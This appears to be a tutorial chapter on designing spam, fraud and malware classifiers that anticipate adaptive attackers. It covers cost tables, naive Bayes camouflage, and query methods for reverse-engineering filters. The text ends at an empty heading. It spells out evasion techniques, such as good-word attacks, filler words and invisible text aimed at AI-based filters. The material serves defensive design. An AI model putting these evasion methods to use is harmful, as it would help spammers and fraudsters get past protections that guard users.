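# Adversary-aware classifier design: building classifiers that anticipate an attacker who adapts to them

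## What an adversary-aware classifier is and when one is needed

An adversary-aware classifier sorts inputs into malicious and innocent ones, and its training or decision rule includes a model of how an attacker will alter malicious inputs to get them through. Such classifiers are useful in spam filtering, malware scanning, fraud detection and intrusion detection, where attackers lose money whenever the classifier works. An ordinary classifier is built on the assumption that future inputs will come from the same distribution as the training data.

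Spam shows how that assumption fails. A filter trained on labelled email weighs words that are more common in spam against words that are more common in ordinary email. It works until spammers add words typical of ordinary email to their messages. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), which formalised the problem, simulated this attack on 481 spam messages. A standard filter missed 94 of the original messages, and all 481 once the spammer could add up to 20 words to each.

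Spammers still do this. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) counts more than a million phishing emails since April 2026 that contain invisible filler words, such as "puppy" and "book", meant to dilute suspicious words such as "rewards" and "expires". Barracuda sells email security and its researchers detected these emails, so the count is evidence of how often attackers try the method but weak evidence of how often it succeeds. IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks* quotes an engineer at another security firm, Sublime Security, on similar hidden text aimed at AI-based filters: "We did not see it work."

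### Why this differs from ordinary drift

Email also changes for reasons that have nothing to do with filters. In *“In vivo” spam filtering*, Fawcett examined a year of archived spam week by week and found that the word "christmas" surged in December and "nigeria" surged with a particular money-transfer scam. In April 2003, large numbers of advertisements for "Iraq's Most Wanted" playing cards arrived, but they soon stopped. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of change concept drift, and the usual remedy is to retrain on recent data.

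Fawcett contrasted these with a different sort of change, in which spammers wrote "v.ia.g.ra" or put junk HTML tags in the middle of words. They did this only because filters searched for the plain words, and they would have altered other features if the filters had relied on those instead. Dalvi and colleagues observed that learning methods built for drift allow for data that changes over time, but not for changes that depend on the classifier.

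Under drift, the data at time t come from a distribution D(t) that does not depend on which classifier the designer deploys. Under attack, they come from D(θ), where θ is the classifier's parameters. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of predictions that influence what they predict, call this dependence the distribution map. A designer who tests a new filter on last month's mail is therefore using data shaped by attackers' responses to the old filter, before they have had a chance to react to the new one.

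Papers on security often blur natural drift and deliberate evasion. *ADAPT* (2025), on malware detection, follows the common practice of calling both "concept drift", so a reader has to check which kind a given method handles. Real data streams contain both. Kochavi and Wolstencroft (2026), in *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion*, describe phishing emails that use invisible characters to hide words from filters. According to The Indian Express' *What is ASCII smuggling* (2026), Microsoft's detections of the technique rose from roughly 21,000 a day to more than 1.3 million in February 2026, reached 2.5 million within four more days, and fell sharply in mid-May. A drift model could not have predicted these changes from the earlier data.

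### Features, errors and utilities

A classifier represents each input as a list of feature values, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), where a feature is a measurable property such as whether a given word occurs in an email. Each input belongs to either the malicious class (+) or the innocent class (−). The designer fits the classifier on a training set of labelled inputs and evaluates it on a separate test set. The classifier makes a false positive when it calls an innocent input malicious, and a false negative when it lets a malicious input through.

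The two errors are seldom equally harmful. Fawcett points out that a missed spam message is a small annoyance, while a filter that deletes a legitimate message may destroy something important without a trace. Designers express this difference in a utility matrix, which records how much they value each combination of the classifier's verdict and the true class. Dalvi and colleagues used the following matrix, with three alternative penalties for blocking legitimate mail.

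| Verdict | Input is malicious | Input is innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 1 | −10, −100 or −1000 |
| Innocent | −1 | 1 |

The attacker has a utility matrix too. In the same experiments, the spammer received a utility of 20 for each spam message the filter let through and 0 otherwise.

### Naive Bayes

Naive Bayes is the simplest classifier that turns such utilities into decisions. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input x belongs to class y is proportional to P(y) × P(x|y), the share of that class in the data times the likelihood of seeing x within it. Nobody can estimate P(x|y) for whole emails, since almost every email is unique. The "naive" step is to treat the features as independent once the class is fixed, so that P(x|y) becomes a product of per-feature likelihoods P(xᵢ|y), each of which the designer gets by counting. Dividing the result for one class by the result for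 the other and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, the log odds:

log P(+|x)/P(−|x) = log P(+)/P(−) + Σᵢ log P(xᵢ|+)/P(xᵢ|−)

The classifier should answer "malicious" when that answer has the higher expected utility. Write U(a, b) for the utility of verdict a when the truth is b. A line of algebra then gives the condition

P(+|x)/P(−|x) > (U(−,−) − U(+,−)) / (U(+,+) − U(−,+))

With the mildest penalty in the table, the right-hand side is (1 + 10)/(1 + 1) = 5.5, and the decision threshold is its natural logarithm, 1.70. With the harshest penalty, the right-hand side is 500.5 and the threshold rises to 6.22. On unaltered mail, switching from the mildest penalty to the harshest raised missed spam messages from 94 to 165 and cut wrongly blocked messages from two to one.

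An invented example, which ignores the small contributions of absent words, shows how filler words change this sum. Suppose spam and innocent mail are equally common, so that the first term is zero. "Rewards" occurs in 20% of spam and 1% of innocent mail, and contributes log 20 = 3.00. "Expires" occurs in 10% and 1%, and contributes 2.30. The total of 5.30 is well above 1.70, so the filter blocks the message. The spammer then keeps the sales pitch intact and adds three words that each occur in 1% of spam and 5% of innocent mail. Each contributes −1.61, so the total drops to 0.47 and the message goes through.

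Ordinary drift also changes values in the same formula. Fawcett cites a month-long trial in which the daily share of spam in one person's mail ranged from 32% to 90%. That variation alone moves the first term between −0.75 and 2.20.

### The linear support vector machine

A linear support vector machine (SVM) also adds up weighted features. It computes a score w·x + b, where w holds one weight per feature and b is a constant, and classifies the input as malicious when the score is positive. Naive Bayes derives each weight from separate counts, whereas SVM training sets all the weights together to separate the two classes.

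Code malicious inputs as y = +1 and innocent ones as y = −1. Training then minimises

½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))

where the sum runs over the training inputs. Each term in it is a hinge loss. The loss is zero for an input on the correct side with a score of at least 1 in size, and grows in a straight line from there: a malicious input that scores 0.4 costs 0.6, and one that scores −2 costs 3. The band between the scores −1 and +1 is the margin. Its width is 2/‖w‖, so keeping the weights small keeps the band wide, and the constant C sets how much the designer will pay in narrower margin for fewer violations. This is one case of the general recipe in Barreno (2008), in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*: total loss on the training data plus a penalty on complexity. A designer who fears false positives can multiply the hinge loss on innocent inputs by a larger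 factor.

In a linear classifier, changing a feature by one unit changes the score by that feature's weight, so the weights show an attacker which changes help most. A classifier can be more accurate on unaltered inputs and still be easier to evade. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, compared naive Bayes with a maximum entropy filter (in effect logistic regression, which like the SVM fits the boundary between the classes directly). With both set to block 10% of legitimate mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam, but it also had more extreme weights. The weights were scaled so that features totalling −1 would get the median blocked spam message past the filter. On that scale, the most negative weight was −0.63 for the maximum entropy filter and −0.13 for naive Bayes. A spammer who could send test messages to the filter needed as few as 9 added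 words to get half of the blocked spam past the maximum entropy filter, and 29 to do the same to naive Bayes.

### Evasion and poisoning

All the attacks described so far are evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters the inputs to a classifier that is already trained. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the designer trains a bad classifier. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, also separates attacks at the training stage from attacks at the deployment stage. Barreno showed that an attacker who controlled just 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes, a widely used spam filter, unusable.

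The methods in the following sections deal with evasion and mostly assume that attackers haven't tampered with the training data, as Dalvi and colleagues did explicitly. That assumption gets weaker once a designer retrains on live traffic, because attackers write part of that traffic.

### The design task in order

The designer starts by writing down what each alteration costs the attacker (the feature-change cost) and what the attacker gains when a malicious input passes as innocent. For a given classifier, these determine the attacker's best response, which is the alteration with the highest gain after subtracting its cost. If even the lowest-cost successful alteration costs more than the attacker would gain, the best response is to leave the input alone.

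The designer then trains the classifier on the inputs that this attacker would send. For neural networks, this usually means adversarial training, which alters the training inputs to raise the model's loss. Testing has to cover both clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unaltered inputs, and accuracy under attack. The attack should target the finished classifier, not its predecessor. The results help the designer choose the assumed attack strength, meaning how far the attacker can or will go. If it is too low, the classifier remains vulnerable. If it is too high, the classifier can lose accuracy on honest inputs to protect against attacks that never come. After deployment, attackers respond to the new classifier, and the designer retrains it with revised costs.

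### When the effort pays

Modelling the attacker is worthwhile only if there is one with something to gain, such as a spammer, fraudster or malware author. The attacker must also still be able to profit after altering the input to evade the classifier. A spammer, for example, has no reason to edit an advertisement so heavily that it no longer sells anything.

The attacker must also be able to change the features that the classifier uses. Invisible text is easy to add, and Barracuda notes that generative AI now writes endless varied filler for free. Features outside the message are harder to change, but attackers can sometimes change them too. The same phishing campaigns were sent through compromised legitimate websites and lookalike domains, set up to pass standard email authentication. Sometimes it is better to take the feature away from the attacker. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle* recommends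 stripping hidden text from an email before any detection engine processes it, which defeats that trick without having to model how hard each feature is to change.

Lastly, the attacker needs some way to learn about the classifier. Complete knowledge, which NIST calls the white-box case, is rare and unnecessary. In Lowd and Meek's study, a spammer with no access to the filter, using only public word counts, needed to add 112 words to get half of the blocked spam past naive Bayes. Sending about 3,000 test messages reduced that to 59 words, and about 62,000 reduced it to 29. Whether the testing is worthwhile depends on scale. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting 10 million emails through, but thought 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. Malware authors can test more easily. *Trident* (2026) cites evidence that they often submit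 early versions to public scanning services such as VirusTotal and revise the code until no scanner flags it.

### When plain retraining is enough

The obvious alternative to modelling the attacker is to retrain on fresh labelled data, and this can work very well. Lowd and Meek added good words to spam and found that the original filters let through between 63% and nearly 100% of the spam they had been blocking. After they retrained the filters on 5,000 recent messages that included altered spam, giving these extra weight, the filters blocked about as much as before the attack. It was the only defence they found effective. But the spammer in that experiment kept using the old word lists, and Lowd and Meek acknowledge that they assume, and hope, that a filter can retrain faster than spammers find new words.

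*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) gives a condition under which repeated retraining, on data that respond to the last classifier, settles on a single stable classifier. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner restate the result, suppose that moving the parameters by a distance d shifts the data distribution by at most εd, that the loss has curvature at least γ in the parameters, and that its gradient changes by at most β per unit of change in the data. Retraining then converges whenever ε < γ/β, meaning that the data respond weakly enough to the classifier. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to the stable classifier by at most εβ/γ. The guarantee does not cover the standard SVM, because the kink in the hinge loss violates the smoothness condition.

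Hardt (2026) proves in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that retraining converges even when the classifier's influence is strong, provided that the designer penalises large predictions enough and some part of the outcome does not depend on the classifier. In the paper's basic model, outcomes respond in proportion to the deployed prediction. An attacker who weighs costs against gains may instead jump from no alteration to a large one, so the result is encouraging for spam or malware but does not guarantee convergence there.

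Even when retraining settles on a stable classifier, a different one might perform better. The stable classifier is the best one for the data that attackers produce in response to it, but another classifier might lead them to produce data that are easier to classify. Finding that other classifier requires anticipating the attacker's response. Adversary-aware design tries to solve this problem, which game theorists call a Stackelberg game because one player commits first and the other responds.

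In practice, retraining is limited by the supply of labels. Labeling malware requires expert reverse engineering or slow analysis in a sandbox. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) notes that neither scales, and that methods for retraining on few labels have not considered evasion. Plain retraining is sensible when the change is mostly seasonal or topical, or when attackers adapt slowly and correct labels arrive within days. For example, a filter that protects a few hundred mailboxes may never need more than plain retraining if users report what gets through.

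## Writing down what changes cost the attacker

A cost function puts a price on every alteration the attacker might make. Designers usually price each feature separately and add up the results. Dalvi and colleagues write Wᵢ(xᵢ, xᵢ′) for the cost of changing feature i from xᵢ to xᵢ′, so that turning a whole input x into x′ costs

W(x, x′) = Σᵢ Wᵢ(xᵢ, xᵢ′)

Leaving a feature alone costs nothing. The unit can be dollars, hours or lost sales, as long as the attacker's gain is in the same unit. That gain is the difference between what a malicious input is worth to the attacker when it gets through and what it is worth when the classifier blocks it:

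ΔU = U(−,+) − U(+,+)

Here U is the attacker's utility, not the designer's. The attacker alters an input only if the classifier would otherwise block it and the least costly alteration that gets it past the classifier costs less than ΔU.

Some inputs are worth more to the attacker than others. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) therefore gives each input its own budget, g(x) − τ, where g(x) is what the input earns and τ is the smallest profit the attacker will accept. *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018) also describes an attacker who weighs the cost of changes against how benign the classifier scores the result. That attacker may keep changing an input that would already get through, to gain a safety margin, whereas one who follows the threshold rule stops as soon as the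 input gets through.

### Choosing the form of the costs

Dalvi and colleagues tried three cost schemes on spam. The simplest charged 1 for each added word, so a gain of 20 limited the spammer to 20 words. The second charged 0.1 for each added character, as if the spammer paid for bandwidth, so the same gain allowed 200 characters. In the third, the spammer could only replace words with synonyms from the WordNet dictionary, at a cost of 1 each. With the mildest penalty for blocking legitimate mail, the standard filter missed all 481 spam messages under the word charge, 477 under the character charge, and 408 under the synonym rule.

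All three schemes also give some changes an infinite cost, which means that the attacker cannot make the change or that it would defeat the purpose of the attack. The spammer could not delete words under the first two schemes, and could use only synonyms under the last. Assigning an infinite cost is a strong claim because it removes the change from every later calculation.

For numerical features, the simplest choice is the linear cost function in Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*:

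a(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ|xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

Here xᵃ is the input the attacker would most like to send, and aᵢ is the cost of moving feature i by one unit. In spam, xᵃ is the email with the best sales pitch. Removing the product's name hurts sales more than removing most other words, so the name gets a larger aᵢ. If every aᵢ is 1, the cost is the number of changed words. Lost reward also counts as a cost. For example, a credit card fraudster who skips certain purchases to avoid suspicion loses what those purchases would have earned.

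The absolute value makes raising a feature cost the same as lowering it, which is often wrong. An old account costs money to buy, while a new one is nearly free. Kireev and colleagues use separate rates for decreases and increases:

Wᵢ(xᵢ, xᵢ′) = cᵢ⁻ max(0, xᵢ − xᵢ′) + cᵢ⁺ max(0, xᵢ′ − xᵢ)

### A fraud example

Suppose a fraudster uses a stolen card to order $380 of goods and can resell them for half that, $190. If the shop blocks the order, the fraudster loses the card, which cost $10. The gain from evasion is 190 − (−10) = $200. The designer draws up this table, with invented prices:

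| Change | Cost to the fraudster |
|---|---|
| Account age, each month older | $4 |
| Account age, any amount younger | $1 |
| Device, from emulator to real phone | $25 |
| Order value, each dollar lower | $0.50 |
| Cardholder's past spending, any change | Infinite |

The charge for a smaller order is the lost resale value. Putting it in the table keeps the gain fixed at $200.

Suppose the cheapest way past the classifier is an account 12 months older, a real phone and an order $100 smaller. These changes cost $48 + $25 + $50 = $123, so the fraudster goes ahead and makes $77. If a stricter classifier demands an account 36 months older, the total rises to $219 and evasion would lose money. But the gain on a $1,900 order is $960, so the fraudster would still pay $219 if the same changes got that order through.

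The table could also be wrong because the additive form counts the cost of each change separately, even when a fraudster can buy two changes together. If a criminal market sells aged accounts bundled with a matching phone profile for $60, the fraudster pays $110 in total, and the attack on the smaller order is profitable again.

### Detours and the triangle inequality

Dalvi and colleagues also assume that a direct change never costs more than a detour through an intermediate value:

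Wᵢ(xᵢ, xᵢ″) ≤ Wᵢ(xᵢ, xᵢ′) + Wᵢ(xᵢ′, xᵢ″)

This is the triangle inequality. They argue that the attacker can always make the change in two steps, so the least costly way of making it can't cost more than the two steps combined. They rely on this inequality when they work backwards from a message to the originals that could have produced it.

They state that all three spam schemes satisfy it, but synonym lists can violate it. "Free" is a synonym of "gratis" in one sense and of "release" in another, so an attacker can get from "gratis" to "release" in two swaps that cost 1 each, although the direct swap has an infinite cost. The two swaps together destroy the sales pitch, so the designer should rule them out by treating the two senses of "free" as separate values. If an indirect route would work for the attacker, the designer should enter its total cost as the cost of the direct swap.

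### Why distances made for images fit badly

Research on image classifiers usually replaces prices with a distance. The attacker may choose any altered image within a fixed radius r of the original, measured by an Lₚ norm:

(Σᵢ |xᵢ′ − xᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p) ≤ r

In the limiting case L∞, no feature may change by more than r. This makes sense for images because every feature is a pixel intensity on the same scale, and small changes to pixels leave the picture looking the same.

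In the fraud example, an L∞ radius of 12 would let the fraudster use an account 12 months older, at a cost of $48, but reduce the order by only $12, at a cost of $6. If the designer codes the device as 0 or 1, switching it always falls within the radius. The norm would also allow changes to the cardholder's past spending, which the fraudster can't alter. Rescaling the features changes these figures, but the norm still wouldn't measure what each change costs.

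Kireev and colleagues add that a fraudster doesn't need the change to be imperceptible. Raising a transaction from $200 to $2,000 succeeds as an attack if it gets through. A small distance can also correspond to a large change in meaning. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, give the example of a loan applicant whose status changes from employed to unemployed, which alters only one feature but makes the applicant a worse risk. Even so, 34 of the 53 studies in their systematic review of attacks on tabular data (records with mixed features such as amounts, dates and categories) used Lₚ norms as an attack objective.

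Some adversary-aware SVMs instead limit how far each feature can move, which raises the same question of whether the limits reflect real costs.

### Substitutes

Assigning each feature a separate cost also misses cases where the attacker can get the same effect from a different feature. Li and Vorobeychik's *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* gives examples such as replacing "money" with "cash", or the letter "o" with a zero. Malicious scripts allow the same kind of substitution, since several Unix commands can copy a file.

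Their cost function puts interchangeable features into a class Fᵢ and charges

c(x′, xᴬ) = Σᵢ min aᵢ|xⱼ′ − xᵢᴬ|

where xᴬ is the attacker's ideal input and the minimum runs over the features j in Fᵢ that the attacker has changed. Suppose that a spammer replaces "money" with "cash" and the filter records only whether each word occurs. The formula compares the new value of "cash", which is 1, with the old value of "money", also 1, so the swap is free. Under Lowd and Meek's uniform cost, one word disappears and another appears, for a total of 2. In Dalvi and colleagues' synonym scheme, each feature is a position in the message, so the swap costs 1. The same edit therefore costs 0, 1 or 2 depending on how the designer sets up the features and the costs.

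On email from the Enron corpus, Li and Vorobeychik found that allowing letter substitutions greatly reduced the cost of evasion, especially when the classes of substitutes were large. A designer who ignores substitutes will underestimate how often an attacker can evade the classifier within budget.

Substitutes also change which features are worth keeping. Designers often drop features that add little accuracy, but a filter that keeps "money" and drops "cash" is easy to evade by replacing one word with the other. In the Enron tests, naive Bayes, SVMs and neural networks tended to do best with more features under attack than on unaltered mail. One simple remedy is to merge each class of substitutes into a single feature that records whether any of them appears. Li and Vorobeychik found that this made filters significantly harder to evade.

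### Links between features

An attacker can make some changes separately but not together. For example, if all of a web page's links are empty, 20% of them can't lead to other sites. Dyrmishi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of feasibility constraint and count how many of the 53 studies satisfied each.

| Constraint | Example | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Some features cannot change | Date of birth | 33 |
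| Values must be valid | Age is a whole number from 0 to 120 | 38 |
| Features must agree with one another | Total debt equals the sum of the separate debts | 28 |

Only 13 studies respected all three. The review covers papers that propose new attacks, so its counts show how researchers model attackers and are weak evidence of what real attackers do.

Writing such rules by hand takes expertise, and Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) tried to automate the work in *CaFA*. Their system attacks neural networks trained on tabular data to test how robust they are. It first mines the training data for denial constraints, which are database rules that list conditions that cannot hold together. It tolerates a few violations of each rule so that one malformed record doesn't eliminate a useful rule. It then alters an input to fool the network and uses a logic solver to adjust the result until it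 satisfies the mined rules.

CaFA measures cost in two ways. For numerical and other ordered features, it divides each change δᵢ by the feature's range Rᵢ and takes the largest result, maxᵢ|δᵢ/Rᵢ|. The experiments capped this at 1/30. CaFA also tries to change as few features as possible, by freezing the least useful ones one at a time. Neither measure requires an estimate of how hard each feature is to change, which makes CaFA easy to apply to a new dataset. But they only approximate effort, since a change of 1/30 of the range may take no effort for one feature and be prohibitively hard for another.

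On a phishing dataset, 58.5% of CaFA's altered inputs both fooled a standard neural network and satisfied the mined rules, compared with 43.5% for the best earlier attack tested. The corresponding figures were 27.3% and 14.1% on bank marketing data, and 32.4% and 25.4% on income data. CaFA changed three or four features on average, out of 10 to 13. Only the phishing data come from a setting with an obvious attacker.

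These results also depend on the quality of the rules. On the bank data, the mined rules caught 75% of records deliberately made inconsistent, but they also rejected about 12% of genuine records. With a much weaker set of rules, CaFA's success rate on those data rose from about 30% to about 78%. A designer who leaves out real constraints will therefore overestimate the attacker's success rate.

In a more direct test, the researchers tried to make the changes by hand on 11 real phishing sites and got up to about 55% of them past their own detector. For one site, they made the URL one character longer with one fewer digit, and added an email function to code that never runs. The page looked the same and still worked. However, the mined rules gave no improvement over changing as few features as possible, because they missed subtle relationships between types of link. With only 11 sites this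 is weak evidence, but it suggests that a designer should check mined rules by trying to build some of the inputs they allow.

### Where the figures come from

Market prices are the best source of cost estimates when they exist. For a Twitter bot detector, Kireev and colleagues assumed that attackers buy accounts, likes and retweets on darknet markets. For card fraud, they let the attacker change only the card type, email domain and device type, because they could outline a way to change each of these and estimate its cost. That is a sensible test for any feature in the table. Prices also need updating when they change. Filler text, for example, is now free because AI can write it.

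Where there is no market, designers have to rely on expert judgement. Most feasibility rules in the literature also come from experts. Dyrmishi and colleagues found 14 studies with handwritten rules linking features and five with automatically extracted ones.

Observed attacks can give the designer a starting point from which to measure an attacker's changes, but they don't show what those changes cost. Li and Vorobeychik treat each malicious input in the training data as the one its sender would prefer to send if there were no classifier. This works less well if attackers were already evading an older classifier when the designer collected the data.

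Kireev and colleagues point out that the designer needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, because a classifier that withstands an attacker with those costs also withstands one with higher costs. By the same logic, estimates of the attacker's gain should err on the high side. A designer who is very unsure of the costs can use probability distributions instead.

### Signs of a wrong cost table

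If the designer sets the costs too high or the assumed budget too low, attackers will profit from changes the designer had dismissed as too expensive. Kireev and colleagues found that an attacker with a budget of 1,000 made high profits against classifiers trained to withstand a budget of 10. In live traffic, the clearest sign of this mistake is confirmed fraud that, by the designer's estimates, should have cost more than it earned, or that contains a change the designer had assigned an infinite cost. Before raising the assumed budget, the designer should look for a substitute or a bundle that makes the change cheap.

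Lost accuracy is one sign that the costs are set too low. On the card fraud data, training against a budget of 30 reduced accuracy so much that ignoring all three changeable features worked better, even though ignoring them lowered accuracy from 75.5% to 68.5%. Another sign is that the predicted alterations never appear in confirmed fraud. This evidence is weaker because successful evasions may go unnoticed until a cardholder complains.

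A table can also have reasonable costs but misstate the attacker's gains. On home loan data, Kireev and colleagues trained classifiers against an attacker with the same budget for every application, though some applications were worth far more than others. For some settings, an attacker who cared about profit earned more per successful attack after this training than before. A designer who tracks only the share of attacks that succeed could miss this, so it helps to track the money lost too. Dyrmishi and colleagues single out just one study that measured success by how much the bank lost.

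## Working out the attacker's best response

After writing down the costs and gains, the designer can work out what a rational attacker would do to each malicious input. Dalvi and colleagues show how to do this for naive Bayes. They assume that the attacker knows the trained filter and the designer's utilities but expects the filter to have no defence against alterations.

### The gap and the cheapest way to close it

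Naive Bayes blocks an input when its log odds exceed the decision threshold. The surplus is the gap:

gap(x) = log P(+|x)/P(−|x) − T

where T is the threshold set by the designer's utilities. The invented spam message about "rewards" that "expire" had a gap of 5.30 − 1.70 = 3.60, so two filler words at 1.61 each would have left it blocked.

In general, changing feature i from xᵢ to another value v reduces the log odds by

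rᵢ(v) = log P(xᵢ|+)/P(xᵢ|−) − log P(v|+)/P(v|−)

Naive Bayes adds up the features separately, so the attacker needs a set of changes whose reductions sum to at least the gap. The cheapest such set produces the minimum-cost camouflage. To find it, let δᵢᵥ be 1 if the attacker changes feature i to v, and 0 otherwise, and solve this integer programme:

minimise Σᵢ Σᵥ Wᵢ(xᵢ, v) δᵢᵥ

subject to Σᵢ Σᵥ rᵢ(v) δᵢᵥ ≥ gap(x), and Σᵥ δᵢᵥ ≤ 1 for every feature i

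The second constraint stops the attacker from giving one feature two values at once. The attacker sends the camouflage only if it costs less than the gain ΔU.

### Why value for money is a bad guide

This is a version of the knapsack problem, which involves choosing among items that each have a weight and a value and can't be split. Here the attacker has to reach a given total reduction at the lowest cost. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

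The obvious shortcut fails. Suppose, for example, that a message has a gap of 2.5 and the spammer can add any of three words.

| Word | Reduction in log odds | Cost | Reduction per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.6 | 1 | 1.6 |
| B | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| C | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

A greedy spammer who picks words by reduction per unit of cost starts with A, which leaves a gap of 0.9, and then adds C, for a total cost of 2.8. C alone would close the whole gap at a cost of 1.8. If getting the message through is worth 2, the optimal spammer uses C and gains 0.2, while the greedy one gives up. A designer who used the greedy method to predict attacks would wrongly expect this message to arrive unaltered.

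### Solving it with dynamic programming

The problem becomes manageable if the designer rounds log odds to whole units. Let F(i, w) be the lowest cost of reducing the log odds by at least w units using only the first i features. Then

F(i, w) = minᵥ [Wᵢ(xᵢ, v) + F(i − 1, w − rᵢ(v))]

where v can also be the current value, which costs nothing and reduces nothing. F is zero once w is zero or less, and infinite if w is still positive when no features are left.

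In tenths, the example has a gap of 25 and reductions of 16, 12 and 27 for words A, B and C. A can't close the gap alone, but A and B together close it for 2. When C becomes available, the spammer can either keep using A and B for 2 or use C alone for 1.8. So F(3, 25) = min(2, 1.8) = 1.8.

If G is the gap in units and feature i has |Xᵢ| possible values, the running time is at most proportional to G Σᵢ|Xᵢ|. Rounding to hundredths instead of tenths makes the answer more precise but takes ten times as long. Rounding the reductions down and the gap up guarantees that the resulting camouflage gets past the filter, although its cost may be slightly above the true minimum.

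Dalvi and colleagues add two pruning rules. The first skips inputs that aren't worth attacking. If the best ratio of reduction to cost is below gap(x)/ΔU, closing the gap would cost the attacker more than the gain, so the attacker leaves the input alone. In the example, the best ratio is 1.6. With a gain of 1.5, the spammer would need a ratio of 2.5/1.5 = 1.67, so the designer can skip the full calculation. With a gain of 1.7, the required ratio is only 1.47, so the designer needs the full calculation, which shows that the attack still costs more than the gain.

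The second rule helps when many changes have the same cost. If several changes to one feature cost the same, the designer keeps only the one with the largest reduction. Then, at each cost level, the designer ranks the remaining changes by reduction and keeps only as many as are needed to close the gap. This step is safe when all changes to the same feature cost the same, as they do when the only option is to add a word. If a feature has changes with different costs, this step can occasionally discard one that is part of the best camouflage.

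The attacker's costs determine how much of this method a designer needs. When every word costs the same, the spammer can simply add the words with the largest reductions first, and the calculation took under 5 milliseconds per email. When longer words cost more, it took about 500 milliseconds per email, or roughly four minutes for 481 spam messages.

### When the attacker can only ask yes-or-no questions

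Most attackers can only test a filter, for example by opening an account behind it and seeing which messages arrive. Lowd and Meek studied how close such an attacker can get to the minimum cost, a problem they call adversarial classifier reverse engineering (ACRE).

In adversarial classifier reverse engineering (ACRE), the attacker knows the features and the costs, and starts with one input that the classifier labels malicious and one that it labels innocent. Each query reveals how the classifier labels one more input. A family of classifiers is ACRE k-learnable if the attacker can always find an input that is labeled innocent and costs at most k times the minimum. The attacker doesn't have to reconstruct the whole classifier to do this, but the number of queries may grow only polynomially with the number of features and the length of the description of the classifier and the starting inputs.

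Linear classifiers with continuous features are easy to attack in this way:

1. The attacker changes the malicious input one feature at a time to match the innocent one. At some point the verdict flips, which gives two inputs that differ in a single feature and lie on opposite sides of the boundary. With n features, this takes at most n queries.
2. A binary search along that feature finds a point very close to the boundary.
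3. The attacker steps a known distance away from the boundary and moves each of the other features until the verdict flips. The distance each one has to move reveals its weight relative to the first feature.
4. The attacker returns to the input they would most like to send and changes only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost, by just enough to get through.

The ratio rule works here because the attacker can change the best feature by exactly the required amount, whereas a spammer can't add 1.56 copies of word A. Lowd and Meek prove that this method gets within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum cost, for any ε above zero.

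Yes-or-no features, such as whether a word is present, are harder. Even working out whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete. But if every change costs the same, the attacker can still get within twice the minimum. They start from the innocent message and treat every difference from their ideal spam as a change they have paid for. They then undo any change that isn't needed, and replace any two changes with a single one, for as long as the message still gets through. If the message cost more than twice the minimum, at least one of these steps would still be possible. (Undoing unnecessary changes would also have saved the greedy spammer, who could have dropped A after adding C.)

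Lowd and Meek tried this on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, with 1,000 runs for each combination of filter and word list. The table gives medians.

| Filter | Words the spammer could use | Words changed | Cost relative to minimum | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 from a dictionary | 23 | 1.14 | 261,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common ones | 34 | 1.11 | 25,000 |
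| Maximum entropy | 23,000 from a dictionary | 10 | 1.17 | 119,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common ones | 12 | 1.11 | 10,000 |

The cost was never more than 1.5 times the minimum. These figures leave out the 16.3% of naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of maximum entropy runs in which the spammer never found two messages on opposite sides of the boundary. The researchers thought a real spammer could usually avoid this problem by editing the subject line or starting from different messages. If so, a designer who assumes the attacker knows everything only slightly overestimates a patient spammer.

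Building a list of good words takes many queries, seemingly too many for one message, but a spammer can reuse the list across a whole campaign. Lowd and Meek, who studied such lists, also considered making the filter give inconsistent answers. They concluded that this would achieve little, because a spammer can repeat each test and average the results, while the deliberate mistakes would affect everyone else's mail.

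When spammers couldn't test the filter, adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so much spam already contained those words. Adding words common in ordinary English helped, but the median blocked message needed between about 850 and 2,100 of them to get through. The lists that worked with far fewer words also took account of how rare each word was in spam.

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended these results to classifiers for which either the malicious or the innocent region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. An example is an anomaly detector that accepts everything within a certain distance of normal traffic.

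When the malicious region is convex and costs are linear, an attacker with budget C needs to test only the inputs that spend all of C on one feature, in either direction. If the classifier blocks all of them, it also blocks every combination of changes costing C or less, because the region is convex. The attacker can therefore approximate the minimum cost of evasion by binary search on C. With 50 features and a minimum known to lie between 1 and 100, six rounds of at most 100 queries each get within 10% of it. The method assumes that the attacker can submit any combination of feature values, which real emails or programs may not allow. If cost is instead measured by straight-line (L₂) distance, the number of queries can grow exponentially with the number of features.

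### Approximating the best response to other models

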